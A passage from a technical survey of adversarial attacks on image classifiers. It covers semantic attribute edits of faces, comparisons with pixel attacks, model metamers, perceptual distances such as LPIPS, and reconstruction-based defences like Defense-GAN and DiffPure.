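In their main experiment, Joshi and colleagues started from a face's own attribute values and computed how the margin would respond to a small change in each value. They changed the values in the direction that lowered the margin, and repeated this until the label changed or they reached a limit on the number of steps. (Their formula for the loss has the two scores in an order that would make the loss zero for every correctly labelled face. This is presumably a misprint, since the attack works.)

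These are the classifiers' accuracies after the attack. As before, "age/gender" means age edits for the gender classifier and gender edits for the age classifier.

| Editor | Attributes optimised | Gender classifier | Age classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Fader Network, one attribute | Eyeglasses | 52% | 70% |
| | Age/gender | 35% | 61% |
| | Nose shape | 14% | 48% |
| One Fader Network, three attributes | Eyeglasses, chubbiness, pale skin | 3% | 12% |
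| | Age/gender, chubbiness, pale skin | 1% | 7% |
| | Eyeglasses, age/gender, smile | 3% | 28% |
| Three Fader Networks in sequence | Eyeglasses, age/gender, nose shape | 18% | 30% |
| | Age/gender, nose shape, eye shape | 20% | 42% |
| | Eyeglasses, nose shape, eye shape | not tested | 31% |
| AttGAN | Eyeglasses, age, pale skin, moustache, hair colour | 70.4% | not tested |
| | The same five and eyebrows | 39.4% | not tested |

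Optimising the shape of the nose alone fooled the gender classifier on 86% of the faces. If attribute edits moved the image in random directions, hardly any of the attacks should have worked. If a worst-case error of half a level per pixel value is enough to change the label, an error in one random direction would typically need to be 222 levels per pixel value. The best combination of three random directions would still need 128, which would destroy the face. So either the attribute directions are far better aligned with the classifier's gradient than random ones, or the edits are extremely large.

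#### Attributes that are correlated with the class

A network trained on celebrity photographs can learn that people with glasses or certain nose shapes are more often men. An edit to these features is then aligned with the network's gradient for gender. Editors can strengthen this effect by changing more than the requested attribute. *AttDiff-GAN* (2026) explains that the directions for different attributes in an editor's internal code are often not at right angles, so editing one attribute easily alters others. A nose edit may therefore also change the jaw or the eyebrows.

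Later attacks use this correlation deliberately. *SemDiff* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) selects attributes that each classifier is sensitive to, such as bushy eyebrows and a strong jawline for gender, and optimises their weights in a diffusion model. Fooling the classifier with a single attribute required a large weight, and such a large weight often changed the picture too much, so the attack combines smaller changes to several attributes.

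*Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) provides some evidence that face classifiers rely on such cues. It added edited faces to the training data of a gender classifier and an age classifier, and both became more accurate for people with make-up and bangs. The original classifiers had probably given these features too much weight, but each was trained on only 1,000 images, which may have made them unusually dependent on superficial cues.

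If the edited attribute correlates with the class, the attack would also succeed more often in one direction. Adding glasses, for example, should cause the classifier to relabel more women as men than men as women. Joshi and colleagues could easily have checked this by reporting results by gender, but they did not.

#### Values from −3 to 3

Optimised edits may also change the label because they can use attribute values outside the normal range of 0 to 1. Changing an attribute from 0 to 3 is three times the change seen in training, so to first order it changes the margin three times as much.

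A large edit does not always change the label. Joshi and colleagues show several single-attribute edits with severe artefacts that the classifier still labelled correctly. They conclude that neural networks are "immune to significant changes in the semantic domain", but this is too strong given how often their own attack succeeded.

The random baseline raises a further problem for both explanations. Ten random draws of a single attribute should cover its range quite thoroughly. If the draws are uniform between −3 and 3, at least one of them is above 2 in 84% of cases. Yet ten draws of nose shape fooled the gender classifier on only 10% of the faces, compared with 86% for the optimised search. So on at least 76% of the faces, some value fooled the classifier but none of the ten draws did.

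Let v be the share of the range that fools the classifier for a given face. Ten draws all miss it with probability (1 − v)¹⁰. If v were the same for every face that the optimised search got wrong, then

(1 − v)¹⁰ = 76/86, so v ≈ 1.2%.

This corresponds to a window about 0.07 wide in a range of 6. If the margin simply fell as the nose became more exaggerated, we would expect much wider windows on many of the faces.

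This has two plausible explanations. The mistakes may occur in small, scattered regions, as Engstrom and colleagues found for rotated photographs. Or the random draws may have come from a narrower range than the optimised values, such as 0 to 1, in which case the comparison is weak evidence of how much optimisation helps. Either would weaken the earlier defence of the random-edit experiments, which depends on the margin changing linearly and the draws covering the whole range.

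The attribute directions are probably so effective because the attributes correlate with the class, and the wide range of attribute values makes the edits large enough to change the label. To separate these two effects, one could repeat the attack with values limited to between 0 and 1, and compare attributes that are equally common in both classes with attributes that are not.

#### When the optimiser does worse than chance

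In the experiment with five AttGAN attributes, ten random draws lowered accuracy to 32.8%, but the optimised search lowered it to just 70.4%. If these figures are not misprinted, at least 67% of the faces had an edit that fooled the classifier, and the search found one for only about 30%. Gradient-based search can get stuck at a setting where every small step makes the attack worse, even though a distant setting would succeed. Ten random draws cover the space more widely, so they can find settings that the search misses.

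The search probably also missed some successful edits with sequences of Fader Networks. Changing only the nose left the gender classifier with 14% accuracy, while changing the nose, age and eye shape in sequence left it with 20%, even though the attacker could have kept age and eye shape near their original values. The comparison is not exact, because the extra passes alter the image even when those two attributes are kept almost constant.

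Joshi and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy under optimised edits, from 70.4% to 39.4%, to adding control over eyebrows. But random draws changed the label slightly less often when the same attribute was added. The drop may therefore reflect how well the optimiser worked in each experiment, since accuracy under optimised edits is only an upper limit on accuracy under the worst possible edit.

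#### The comparison with pixel attacks

Joshi and colleagues also compared their edits with attacks that can change every pixel separately. To make the comparison fair, they let these attacks change each pixel value by up to 1.74, the largest change in any of their multi-attribute edits:

| Attack | Accuracy of the gender classifier |
|---|---|
| FGSM, a single step along the gradient's signs | 91.6% |
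| PGD, many smaller steps | 26.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner, a stronger optimisation method | 0% |
| Best multi-attribute edit | 1% |

Since pixel values run from −1 to 1, a limit of 1.74 barely limits an attacker, who could turn every photograph into the same grey square without changing any value by more than 1. The two-class classifier would then give every face the same label, and its accuracy would be the share of faces in that class. The 91.6% accuracy under FGSM therefore shows that one huge step along a local gradient is a poor attack, not that the classifier is robust. We also can't judge from the table whether semantic edits are more or less effective than pixel changes of a small, equal size.

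### Does the theorem depend on the image dimension?

Joshi and colleagues argue that an attacker who can edit few attributes is weak because the attack has few dimensions. They support this with a theorem about a simplified case with two classes of images, whose averages are θ* and −θ* and whose random variation has standard deviation σ. A linear classifier labels each image by the sign of its dot product with a weight vector ŵ of length 1. The attacker can move an image only along k perpendicular directions, the unit-length columns of a matrix U, and can change no pixel value by more than ε.

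The theorem defines a penalty

P = k ‖U‖_{∞,1} ‖ŵᵀU‖_∞ ε.

If ŵ · θ* is at least P, the probability β that the attacker can cause a mistake satisfies

β ≤ exp(−(ŵ · θ* − P)² / 2σ²).

A smaller penalty therefore gives a better guarantee. The last norm, ‖ŵᵀU‖_∞, is the alignment of ŵ with the best-aligned of the k directions. Joshi and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier one for pixel attacks in which √d appears, and say that theirs depends on the number of attributes instead. (They describe this dependence as √k in the text, but the formula contains k.)

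The image dimension can still enter through ‖U‖_{∞,1}. The notation is ambiguous, but the proof works only if the norm means the largest possible sum of the absolute values of the entries of Uᵀv when every entry of v lies between −1 and 1. With a single direction u, this equals the sum of the absolute values of u's entries. If the direction changes all pixel values equally, each entry is 1/√d in size and the sum is √d, which is about 443 for a 256 × 256 RGB image.

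When k = 1, the attacker has a single direction u. If u points along the classifier's weights, the alignment is 1 and P = 443ε, which is as large as the penalty for an unrestricted pixel attack. If u is random, the alignment is about 1/443 and P is about ε. The number of directions is the same in both cases, so the difference in P comes from the alignment. As in the first-order account, the theorem's guarantee is strong when the directions are poorly aligned with the classifier, but it can be as weak as the pixel-attack guarantee for a single well-aligned attribute.

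The theorem also sets only an upper limit on the number of mistakes, so it can't show that adding attributes makes an attack succeed. A synthetic experiment by Joshi and colleagues gives more direct evidence. They trained a small network on noisy 10 × 10 images of digits and attacked it within subspaces of different sizes. Accuracy fell as the number of dimensions rose, as the rule by Fawzi and colleagues predicts. But with only 100 pixel values, a random direction is 10 times weaker than the worst case, compared with 443 times for the faces.

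### Searching the editor's feature map

Qiu and colleagues compared a search over attribute values with a much less restricted search inside the same editor. The attacker wants an edited face to match a chosen stranger. The editor first produces one feature map for the original attributes and another for the new ones, such as blond hair.

In the attribute search, the attacker varies a single number α between 0 and 1, which blends the old and new attributes. In the feature-map search, the attacker chooses a separate blending weight for every entry of the map:

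blended map = β ⊙ (map for old attributes) + (1 − β) ⊙ (map for new attributes)

Here β is an array of weights between 0 and 1 with the same shape as the map, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. A smoothness penalty pushes neighbouring weights towards similar values.

The table shows the share of 1,280 faces that a verifier based on ResNet-101 matched to the stranger. The two columns on the right use thresholds that allow 0.1% and 0.01% false matches. The number of weights follows from the map sizes in Qiu and colleagues' supplement.

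| What the attacker varies | Weights | Success at 0.1% | Success at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute values | 1 | 0.08% | 0% |
| First map after the image is fully shrunk | 401,408 | 99.38% | 59.53% |
| Second such map | 401,408 | 100% | 98.44% |
| Last map before enlargement | 401,408 | 100% | 99.45% |
| Map after one enlargement | 802,816 | 100% | 97.58% |
| Map after two enlargements | 1,605,632 | 99.69% | 73.52% |

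A success rate of 0.08% corresponds to one face. On each of the four verifiers, the attribute search succeeded on between one and four faces, the same number as the unoptimised edits in the earlier control, so optimising α brought no measurable benefit.

This failure is consistent with both explanations of Joshi and colleagues' success. Qiu and colleagues chose attributes that should not affect identity, so these were probably poorly aligned with the verifier's gradient. Also, α could not exaggerate an attribute beyond its normal range. The task was also much harder, since the edited face had to match one particular stranger rather than just cross the boundary between two classes.

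Qiu and colleagues conjecture that the feature-map search works because the larger space offers more freedom. The search can adjust 401,408 weights instead of one, which is more than ten for each of the edited image's 112 × 112 × 3 = 37,632 pixel values. But at the stricter threshold, the last map in the table has a much lower success rate than the most successful one, despite having four times as many weights. The location of the weights within the network also matters, perhaps because the middle layers represent larger parts of the face.

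The search can create details that no setting of the attribute values would produce, so the result may not be an attribute edit. If all the weights are equal, the output is a blend of a face with its old attributes and one with new attributes. But if the weights differ, the attacker can take one channel of the left cheek from the blond version and another from the original, and the resulting image need not correspond to any hair colour.

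The attack can use only the differences that the edit creates, because a weight has no effect where the two maps are identical. Qiu and colleagues observed that the changes were concentrated in regions related to the attribute. At the stricter threshold, edits of the whole face, such as pale skin, succeeded more often than local ones, such as a slightly open mouth, perhaps because they give the attacker more differences to use.

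The attack also differs from adding pixel noise to an edited face. Qiu and colleagues tested both methods on three verifiers they had not optimised against. The verifiers matched 3.5 to 14.5% of the pixel-noise images to the stranger, compared with 10.8 to 23.6% of the images from the feature-map search.

This is probably best described as an adversarial perturbation guided by an edit. The result shows that a verifier can match almost none of an editor's ordinary outputs to the wrong person and still be fooled by carefully chosen combinations of those outputs' features. Testing a verifier on ordinary outputs therefore reveals little about its invariance to the worst image the same decoder can produce.

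### Random draws with a diffusion editor

Random edits can also change the label when an attacker tries many of them at increasing strength. *Decision-Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models* (Wang and Cullina, 2026) presents an attack for when the attacker learns only whether the label has changed. The attack adds random noise to the compressed version of a photograph, previews the diffusion model's output, and submits the preview to the classifier. It tries up to 50 noise samples at one strength. If none changes the label, it adds more noise and tries again. Once a sample succeeds, the attack adjusts the noise to bring the picture closer to the original while keeping the wrong label.

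Wang and Cullina report that many noise directions can change the label when the editing strength is high, but that such changes are harder to find at low strength. This is compatible with the calculation for random pixel errors, in which random directions are almost harmless, because the noise here is random only before the diffusion model processes it. The model turns it into plausible changes to an animal's fur, shape or surroundings, and an ImageNet classifier responds much more strongly to these than to random pixel noise.

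The final denoising steps can also undo a successful attack. Wang and Cullina found that the classifier might mislabel the preview but label the finished picture correctly. They therefore repeat the process, usually with less noise each time, so that less denoising remains to reverse the change.

With up to 50 draws at each strength, the worst-case rate of label change can be much higher than the average rate. If each draw had a 2% chance of changing the label, at least one of 50 independent draws would change it for 64% of the photographs, even without using the classifier's gradient.

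## How classifier invariance differs from human-perceived similarity

Joshi and colleagues based their claim of immunity to semantic changes on edited faces that the classifier still labelled with the right gender despite severe artefacts. They also ask whether "naturalness" is a strong defence, since an attacker limited to realistic edits might have too little freedom to fool a classifier reliably. These faces cannot support that idea, because they do not look natural. They are also weak evidence of immunity, because Joshi and colleagues chose faces the classifier got right and do not say how many equally damaged faces it got wrong. With two classes, a classifier that had lost all useful information would still be right about half the time.

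The pictures are also consistent with the artefacts having left intact the few cues, such as hair length and make-up, that are enough for a gender classifier. A person who sees such a face notices that something is badly wrong but still recognises a woman. The classifier may give the same answer only because none of its features measure the damage.

### What counts as the same image

People and a classifier can respond to a changed image in four combinations:

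| | The classifier keeps its label | The classifier changes its label |
|---|---|---|
| People see the same thing | An editor rebuilds a woman's face and blurs one mole. Everyone still answers "female". | Someone adds noise too faint to notice. People still answer "female", but the classifier answers "male". |
| People see something different | Someone adds strokes to a handwritten 3 so that it reads as an 8. The classifier still answers "3". | Someone replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. People and the classifier both change their answer. |

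The faint noise is the classic adversarial example, to which the classifier is too sensitive. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "invariance-based adversarial example" for the redrawn 3, to which the classifier is not sensitive enough.

Which cell an edit belongs in depends on what "the same" means. Suppose an editor adds glasses to a woman's face. The two pictures look different but show the same person. They belong to the same class for gender recognition but to different classes for glasses detection. If a gender classifier's output changes from "female" to "male", the edit falls in the bottom right cell when the pictures are compared by appearance, as if people and the classifier agreed. Comparing them by person or by gender shows that the classifier has made a mistake.

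The damaged faces look different from the originals, but if people would still give them the same gender, the classifier was right to keep its label. Jacobsen and colleagues call a change "semantic" if it alters the class that people assign and "nuisance" if it does not. By these definitions, most of the edits by Joshi and colleagues are nuisance changes, and a good gender classifier should be invariant to them.

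### How to test whether a classifier relies on a few cues

One could increase the damage in steps and compare how people and the classifier label gender at each step. If the classifier recognises faces roughly as people do, its margin should shrink as the damage increases, and it should start to make mistakes at about the same level of damage as they do. If it relies on a few cues, it should stay confident about faces that people can no longer identify as male or female, as long as those cues remain.

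A second condition would leave the faces undamaged and change only the hair and make-up. People would mostly keep their answers, while a classifier that depends on these cues would often change its label.

Joshi and colleagues ran neither condition. Other researchers have tested a more general version of the question by constructing different images that produce the same network outputs and checking whether people also see the images as the same.

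### Different pictures with identical scores

Jacobsen and colleagues built a classifier that can run backwards. It turns the d numbers of an image into another list of d numbers, from which it can recover the image exactly, whereas ordinary networks discard information from layer to layer. The first 1,000 numbers in the new list are the scores for the ImageNet classes, and the rest play no part in the classification. To construct a test image, they joined the scores from one photograph to the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards.

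The constructed images had exactly the same scores as the first photograph but looked like the second. The classifier is therefore perfectly score-invariant to this change, even though the picture now shows a different object. The network was about as accurate as an ordinary ResNet-18, with an ImageNet error rate of 29.5% compared with 30.4%. Jacobsen and colleagues found the same failure in an ordinary ResNet-152 when they adjusted the pixels of one image until its scores approximately matched those of another.

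The constructed image cannot be identical to the second photograph, which has its own scores, so it must differ slightly from that photograph. It is a classic adversarial example relative to the second photograph, because it looks nearly the same but gets a different label, and an example of excessive invariance relative to the first. Jacobsen and colleagues make the general point that the same image can be an example of both kinds of failure, depending on the reference image.

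Jacobsen and colleagues blame classifiers' invariance to meaningful changes on the cross-entropy loss. Once a few features predict the label well, this loss does little to make the network use other relevant information in the image. They illustrate this by training a network to classify points in 100 dimensions as lying on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 10. The network reached 100% accuracy, yet they could move points from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing its prediction. A second classifier, trained on the numbers that the first one ignored, did not fail in this way, so the information was available. They therefore propose an additional loss that penalises the network for leaving class information in the unused numbers.

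This makes the few-features explanation of the damaged faces more plausible, though it does not confirm it for that particular gender classifier.

It also seems to contradict the experiment in which Teterwak and colleagues rebuilt colours, textures and backgrounds from a classifier's scores alone. If a list of scores fits almost any picture, nobody should be able to tell from the scores what the original looked like. But their generator had learned to produce natural photographs, and probably only a narrow range of these, all similar to one another, fits a given list of 1,000 scores. Among all possible arrangements of pixels, the same list also fits pictures of quite different things. An attribute editor's output lies between natural photographs and arbitrary pixels, because it stays close to a photograph but contains patterns that no camera produces. Stable scores are therefore better evidence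 of preserved content when the output is realistic than when it has severe artefacts.

### Metamers

Metamers are stimuli that are physically different but look the same. For example, two mixtures of light with different wavelengths can produce the same yellow, because the eye has only three types of colour sensor. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to artificial networks. A model metamer of a photograph is a different image that produces nearly the same activations at a chosen layer of the network.

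To make a metamer, the researchers started from random noise and adjusted its pixels step by step until the activations at a chosen layer of the network matched those of a photograph. All later layers then match too, including the output. They kept a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's far more closely than those of random pairs of images match each other, and if the network gave it the same class as the photograph. They then showed the metamers to people, who chose one of 16 categories, such as airplane or dog, for each.

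Feather and colleagues tested whether people could name the object in the metamer, not whether it looked identical to the photograph. Requiring identical appearance would be too strict, because a network trained only to name objects may legitimately discard other details. But if the network recognises objects by the same features as people do, people should at least be able to name the object in the metamer.

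People could generally recognise metamers from early layers. The metamers became harder to recognise from layer to layer, and by the last layers people were close to the 6% expected from guessing. Many of these images looked like noise, although the networks classified them as reliably as the photographs. Feather and colleagues found this decline in all ten object classifiers in their main experiments, including five trained on larger datasets. Metamers from networks trained without labels were no easier to recognise, nor were those from networks trained on stylised pictures to rely less on texture.

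Adversarial training made networks' metamers more recognisable to people, though still less recognisable than natural images. Training on equally large random perturbations did not have this effect.

#### How the search method changes the result

Earlier studies had disagreed about whether the late layers of ordinary networks share human invariances. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, traced the disagreement to the search for matching images. Starting from a random image, the search minimises

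‖h(x') − h(x)‖ / ‖h(x)‖ + λR(x'),

where h gives the features in the network's second-to-last layer, x is the target photograph and R is an optional extra term. Some studies had used no extra term. Others had chosen one that favours smooth, natural-looking images, which makes the results easier for people to recognise whatever the network does. Nanda and colleagues added a third version, in which R rewards images that look as different as possible from the target according to LPIPS.

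For the version without an extra term, they ran two surveys with paid online workers. In one, workers saw the constructed image and chose whether it looked more like the target photograph or the random starting image. In the other, workers matched constructed images to three photographs, where random guessing would give 33% accuracy. The last column shows the results of the first survey's comparison when LPIPS makes the choice instead of people.

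| ImageNet classifier | People chose the target | People matched correctly | LPIPS chose the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.0% | 33.3% | 1.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 5.3% | 38.4% | 0.4% |
| VGG16 | 0.0% | 34.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 93.2% | 96.0% | 53.4% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 99.5% | 99.5% | 53.6% |
| VGG16, adversarially trained | 95.5% | 91.8% | 59.4% |

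For the ordinary networks, people almost always found the constructed image more similar to noise than to the photograph. The adversarially trained networks' high scores look better than the results of Feather and colleagues, but the tasks were easier. People can judge an image to be closer to a photograph than to noise from a rough resemblance in colour and layout, but they need considerably more than that to name the object.

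Nanda and colleagues used LPIPS for this comparison, and the extra term changed the results greatly. For the ordinary ResNet-50, the share of constructed images closer to the target rose from 0% to 16% with the term that favours natural images. For the adversarially trained version, it fell from 51% to 14% with the term that rewards differences. So even a network whose constructed images usually resemble the target also has matching images that do not, which is the gap between average and worst-case invariance applied to features.

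Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on ImageNet photographs, from 76.1% for the ordinary ResNet-50 to 62.8% for the adversarially trained one. It did not always work, either. People chose the target for only 39% of the images from an adversarially trained VGG16 on CIFAR-10, compared with 96% for a ResNet-18.

#### Replies to the metamer results

People might have invariances of their own. If we could search a human brain for matching images, or metamers, as we can search a network, one person's metamers might look like noise to everyone else. Feather and colleagues concede that nobody can test this directly. They argue, however, that such invariances are not an unavoidable part of recognising objects, because adversarial training and a change of architecture both made networks' metamers more recognisable. They also found that people recognised a network's metamers about as often as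 other networks did, which suggests that each network has invariances that neither people nor other networks share. These results show that networks can improve, but they don't show that human vision is free of the problem.

A more important limitation for reconstruction is that these searches start from noise, whereas an attribute editor starts from a photograph and usually stays close to it. The metamers show that a network's late features can stay almost the same while everything a person would recognise disappears, but not that this happens when an editor smooths a cheek. Even so, they show that unchanged labels, scores or even late features do not establish that an editor has preserved what people see.

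### When a classifier becomes too robust

Adversarial training seems to bring networks closer to human perception, but more robustness is not always better. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) shows that defences against small perturbations can make a classifier ignore changes that matter. Such a defence typically trains the classifier to keep its label for every image within a fixed distance of the original. If the distance is large enough, it includes images that people would put in another class, such as a handwritten digit that a few altered strokes have turned into a different one.

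The problem is clearest in a classifier with certified robustness, which means there is a proof that no change to an image within a chosen distance can alter the predicted label. If such a change turns one digit into another, the classifier is guaranteed to keep the original label, which is no longer correct.

This need not conflict with the benefits that Feather and Nanda found. Images within a small distance of a photograph of a dog all show that dog, so training a network to ignore their differences removes a sensitivity that people don't have. The training becomes harmful when the distance is large enough to include images of another class. Reconstruction error in a face is probably much too small to change the class for a gender classifier, but it may be large enough for a classifier that reads small text or distinguishes car models. If an editor turns a 3 on a number plate into an 8,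 a classifier that still answers "3" has misread the edited image, even though its answer matches the original label.

### Are newer networks closer to people?

Results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, repeated the metamer experiment with an improved search and newer networks, including vision transformers. Late-layer metamers of single networks were still unrecognisable. They then searched for images that matched a photograph in several networks at once, to reduce the influence of any one network's peculiarities.

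This worked for a group of four convolutional networks, whose late-layer metamers were recognisable, but failed for a group of four transformers. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images, but other networks often misclassified them. Lukas and colleagues measured recognisability with about 25 other networks instead of people. The correlation that Feather and colleagues found makes this a reasonable substitute, but it came from an earlier set of networks and may be weaker for transformers.

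In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) tested human perception more directly by changing photographs gradually and measuring how much they could change them before people noticed. They used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to choose the kinds of change. For an early, a middle and a late layer, they summarised which features tend to occur together in an image, and found the main directions in which these summaries vary across 1,000 photographs. Then they altered a photograph along one of these directions at a time.

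Eight participants each saw the original and the altered picture for a fifth of a second, then a third picture identical to one of them, and said which one it matched. The next change was smaller after two correct answers in a row and larger after a mistake. Each participant completed 25 trials in each of 54 conditions.

People noticed changes based on the middle and late layers much sooner than changes based on the early layer. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network's early layer matches human vision less well than its later ones. This seems to contradict Feather and colleagues' finding because the two experiments look for different mismatches. Feather and colleagues looked for information that people need but the network discards, and an early layer passes that test easily because it discards very little. Kamao and colleagues looked for differences that the network registers but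 people overlook, which are common in an early layer. They tested eight people and one network, and showed the pictures away from the centre of gaze, where vision is coarser.

Their procedure would suit reconstruction error well. One could show people the images x + t(G(x, a) − x), which contain a fraction t of the reconstruction error, and increase t from zero. One could then compare the value of t at which people notice a difference with the value at which the classifier's label changes. If the label changes first, the classifier is more sensitive than people. If the label stays the same well after people notice, the classifier tolerates visible damage, and one could use the tests described earlier to find out why.

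In models that combine vision with language, the answer can be less invariant than the visual features, whereas in an ordinary classifier identical features guarantee the same label. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tested six vision-language models on whether two pictures showed the same character. The models were almost always right about printed and handwritten English letters, but failed badly when one picture was a rotated copy of the other. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the part that processes images seemed to represent the rotated copies as equivalent, but the text answers did not reflect this. With characters from less familiar scripts, a model in some cases even described two identical images as different characters.

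### Distances fitted to human judgements

If pixel differences and classifier labels are both poor guides to what people see, an obvious alternative is a distance fitted to human judgements. LPIPS starts from a network already trained on ImageNet. For two images x and x', it computes

d(x, x') = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (hₗₚ(x) − hₗₚ(x'))‖²,

where hₗₚ is the normalised list of features at position p in layer l, Nₗ is the number of positions, and wₗ contains one weight per feature. The weights come from a survey in which people saw a small patch of an image and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original. Training adjusts the weights so that the version people chose tends to have the smaller distance.

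DreamSim (2023) applied the idea to whole pictures. It used a text-to-image model to generate about 20,000 sets of three images, each with a reference and two variations that could differ in pose, layout or content as well as in fine detail. People again chose the variation closer to the reference. DreamSim then fine-tuned several pretrained vision transformers so that the features of the chosen variation lay closer to those of the reference.

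Both methods learn which of two images is closer, not how close an image has to be to keep its class or show the same person. Photographs of two strangers in the same pose and light may well be closer than two photographs of one person from different angles. LPIPS, like the average pixel error, averages over positions, so a missing mole or an altered letter may hardly affect it, even if that detail determines who the person is or what a word means.

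More survey data cannot fully solve this. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* proves that constructing a distance that always agrees with human labels would be as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. Under such a distance, two images of the same class would always be closer than two images of different classes, so one labelled example per class would be enough to classify any new image correctly, by choosing the class of the nearest example.

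For 64 images, Teterwak and colleagues asked four people which of two reconstructions was closer to the original. People preferred the new method to an older one in 87.5% of cases, but the older one had a slightly better LPIPS distance (0.309 against 0.314, where lower is closer). Teterwak and colleagues suspect this is because the older method was trained on a loss very similar to LPIPS. The same problem can affect attribute editors, many of which now include LPIPS in their training. A low LPIPS distance then partly reflects that training.

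In the surveys by Nanda and colleagues, LPIPS correctly separated ordinary networks from adversarially trained ones. But it selected the target for only 54% of the images from the adversarially trained ResNet-50, while people selected it for 99.5%. It also ranked VGG16 first among the three adversarially trained networks instead of second. Kamao and colleagues adjusted the changes based on each layer until people detected them equally often, but LPIPS still gave clearly different distances for different layers.

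A given LPIPS distance also affects some classifiers much more than others. Teterwak and colleagues passed their rebuilt images back through the classifier and counted how often it repeated its original label, among images it had first classified correctly. An adversarially trained network did so for only 54% of images, at an average LPIPS distance of 0.31, and an ordinary network for 49%, at 0.38. In the earlier experiment with smiling faces, the encoder's reconstructions had a larger distance of 0.44, but accuracy fell by only 1.4 points. The two sets of images differ in size and content, so the distances are only roughly comparable, but smile classification evidently tolerates a larger distance than classification into 1,000 kinds of object.

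### What people have said about edited faces

For faces, the most direct evidence would come from asking people, as Qiu and colleagues did for their optimised edits, which made a face verifier accept one person as another. Participants saw an original photograph and its adversarial version for two seconds, in random order, and then had unlimited time to choose the more reasonable-looking one. Seventy-seven people gave 2,620 answers, at most 50 each, and five different people judged each adversarial image.

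| Adversarial image shown next to the original | Share of trials in which people preferred it |
|---|---|
| Attribute edit, optimised for the strict threshold (0.01% false matches) | 39.14% |
| Pixel attack, optimised for the strict threshold | 30.27% |
| Attribute edit, optimised for the looser threshold (0.1% false matches) | 45.42% |

A result of 50% would mean that people had no preference between the original and the altered photograph. Qiu and colleagues describe 45.42% as very close to this, but their stated margin of error is 1.96 points, so people still preferred the originals slightly more often than chance would explain. The stricter threshold requires a closer match with the stranger, which takes larger changes, and these were easier to see.

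Participants also did not compare the originals with faces that were only reconstructed, or with ordinary edits, so we can't tell how much of their preference for the originals comes from the optimisation and how much from StarGAN's usual errors. Adding both comparisons would have required only two more sets of images.

More importantly, the question was about how reasonable a picture looked, not whom it showed. An editor could replace a face with a flawless portrait of someone else and still score close to 50%. The study is therefore evidence that the adversarial faces look fairly natural, but not that people still recognise the original person. If people don't, the verifier's answer is less clearly a mistake.

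A study could compare human judgements with the verifier's by showing participants an edited face beside a second, unedited photograph and asking whether both show the same person. Half of the second photographs should show the original person and half the stranger whom the verifier accepted as a match. Running the test on untouched photographs, reconstructions, ordinary edits and optimised edits would show at which stage people stop recognising the person, and whether the verifier fails at the same stage. The participants should not know the people in the pictures, because someone who recognises a person from the hair or the setting could answer correctly even if the editor had changed the face beyond recognition. This matters for CelebA, which consists entirely of celebrities.

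## Methods that rely on classifiers tolerating reconstruction

Some methods pass every image through a generative model before a classifier labels it. They fail if reconstruction itself changes the prediction, so they provide a practical test of the tolerance that Joshi and colleagues inferred.

### Reconstructing images to remove an attack

Adversarial purification is a defence that rebuilds each input with a generative model before classifying it. The model is trained only on ordinary images, so it should reproduce the picture without the attacker's perturbation.

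Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, used a GAN that turns a code z into an image G(z). For each input x, their method works as follows:

1. Choose R random starting codes.
2. Adjust each code over L steps of gradient descent to reduce the squared distance between G(z) and x.
3. Give the closest of the resulting images to the classifier.

The tests used MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing. The table shows accuracy with ten starting codes. The single-step attack was computed on a different network.

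| Steps (L) | Digits, no attack | Digits, attacked | Clothing, no attack | Clothing, no attack, classifier trained on reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 91.41% | 79.98% | 75.95% | 80.37% |
| 200 | 97.12% | 91.55% | 83.73% | 91.45% |
| 400 | 98.08% | 93.07% | 85.57% | 94.90% |
| 1,600 | 99.67% | 90.08% | 91.25% | 96.40% |

More steps bring the reconstruction closer to the input, which improves accuracy on unattacked images. Accuracy on attacked images falls again after 400 steps because the reconstruction starts to reproduce the attack.

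Samangouei and colleagues expected that, in theory, training the classifier on originals or reconstructions would make no difference. On clothing pictures, accuracy differed by 4 to 9 percentage points. With only one starting code and 100 steps, it differed by 28 points (56.0% when trained on originals, 84.3% when trained on reconstructions). The exact figures call for some caution because one of them, 96.4%, is higher than any of their four other classifiers scored on untouched clothing pictures. But the gap appears at every setting they tried, so much of the tolerance came from training the classifier on reconstructions.

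One gender classifier trained on reconstructed CelebA faces at 64 × 64 pixels scored 96.5% on untouched faces and 92.6% on faces that were reconstructed after a single-step attack. Reconstruction alone therefore probably lowered its score by no more than four points.

### Purification with added noise

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, replaced the GAN with a diffusion model. Their method, DiffPure, follows the procedure of SDEdit without a new text description. It first mixes the input with random noise ε:

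noisy image = √q · x + √(1 − q) · ε

Here q falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. After denoising, the classifier labels the result.

A typical setting for CIFAR-10 is 100 of 1,000 steps, at which q is about 0.90 under the usual noise schedule. With pixel values from −1 to 1, the noise then has a standard deviation of 0.32, or about 41 of 255 levels. The attacks in these tests change each pixel value by at most 8 levels, so the noise largely masks them, but it also masks fine detail in the picture.

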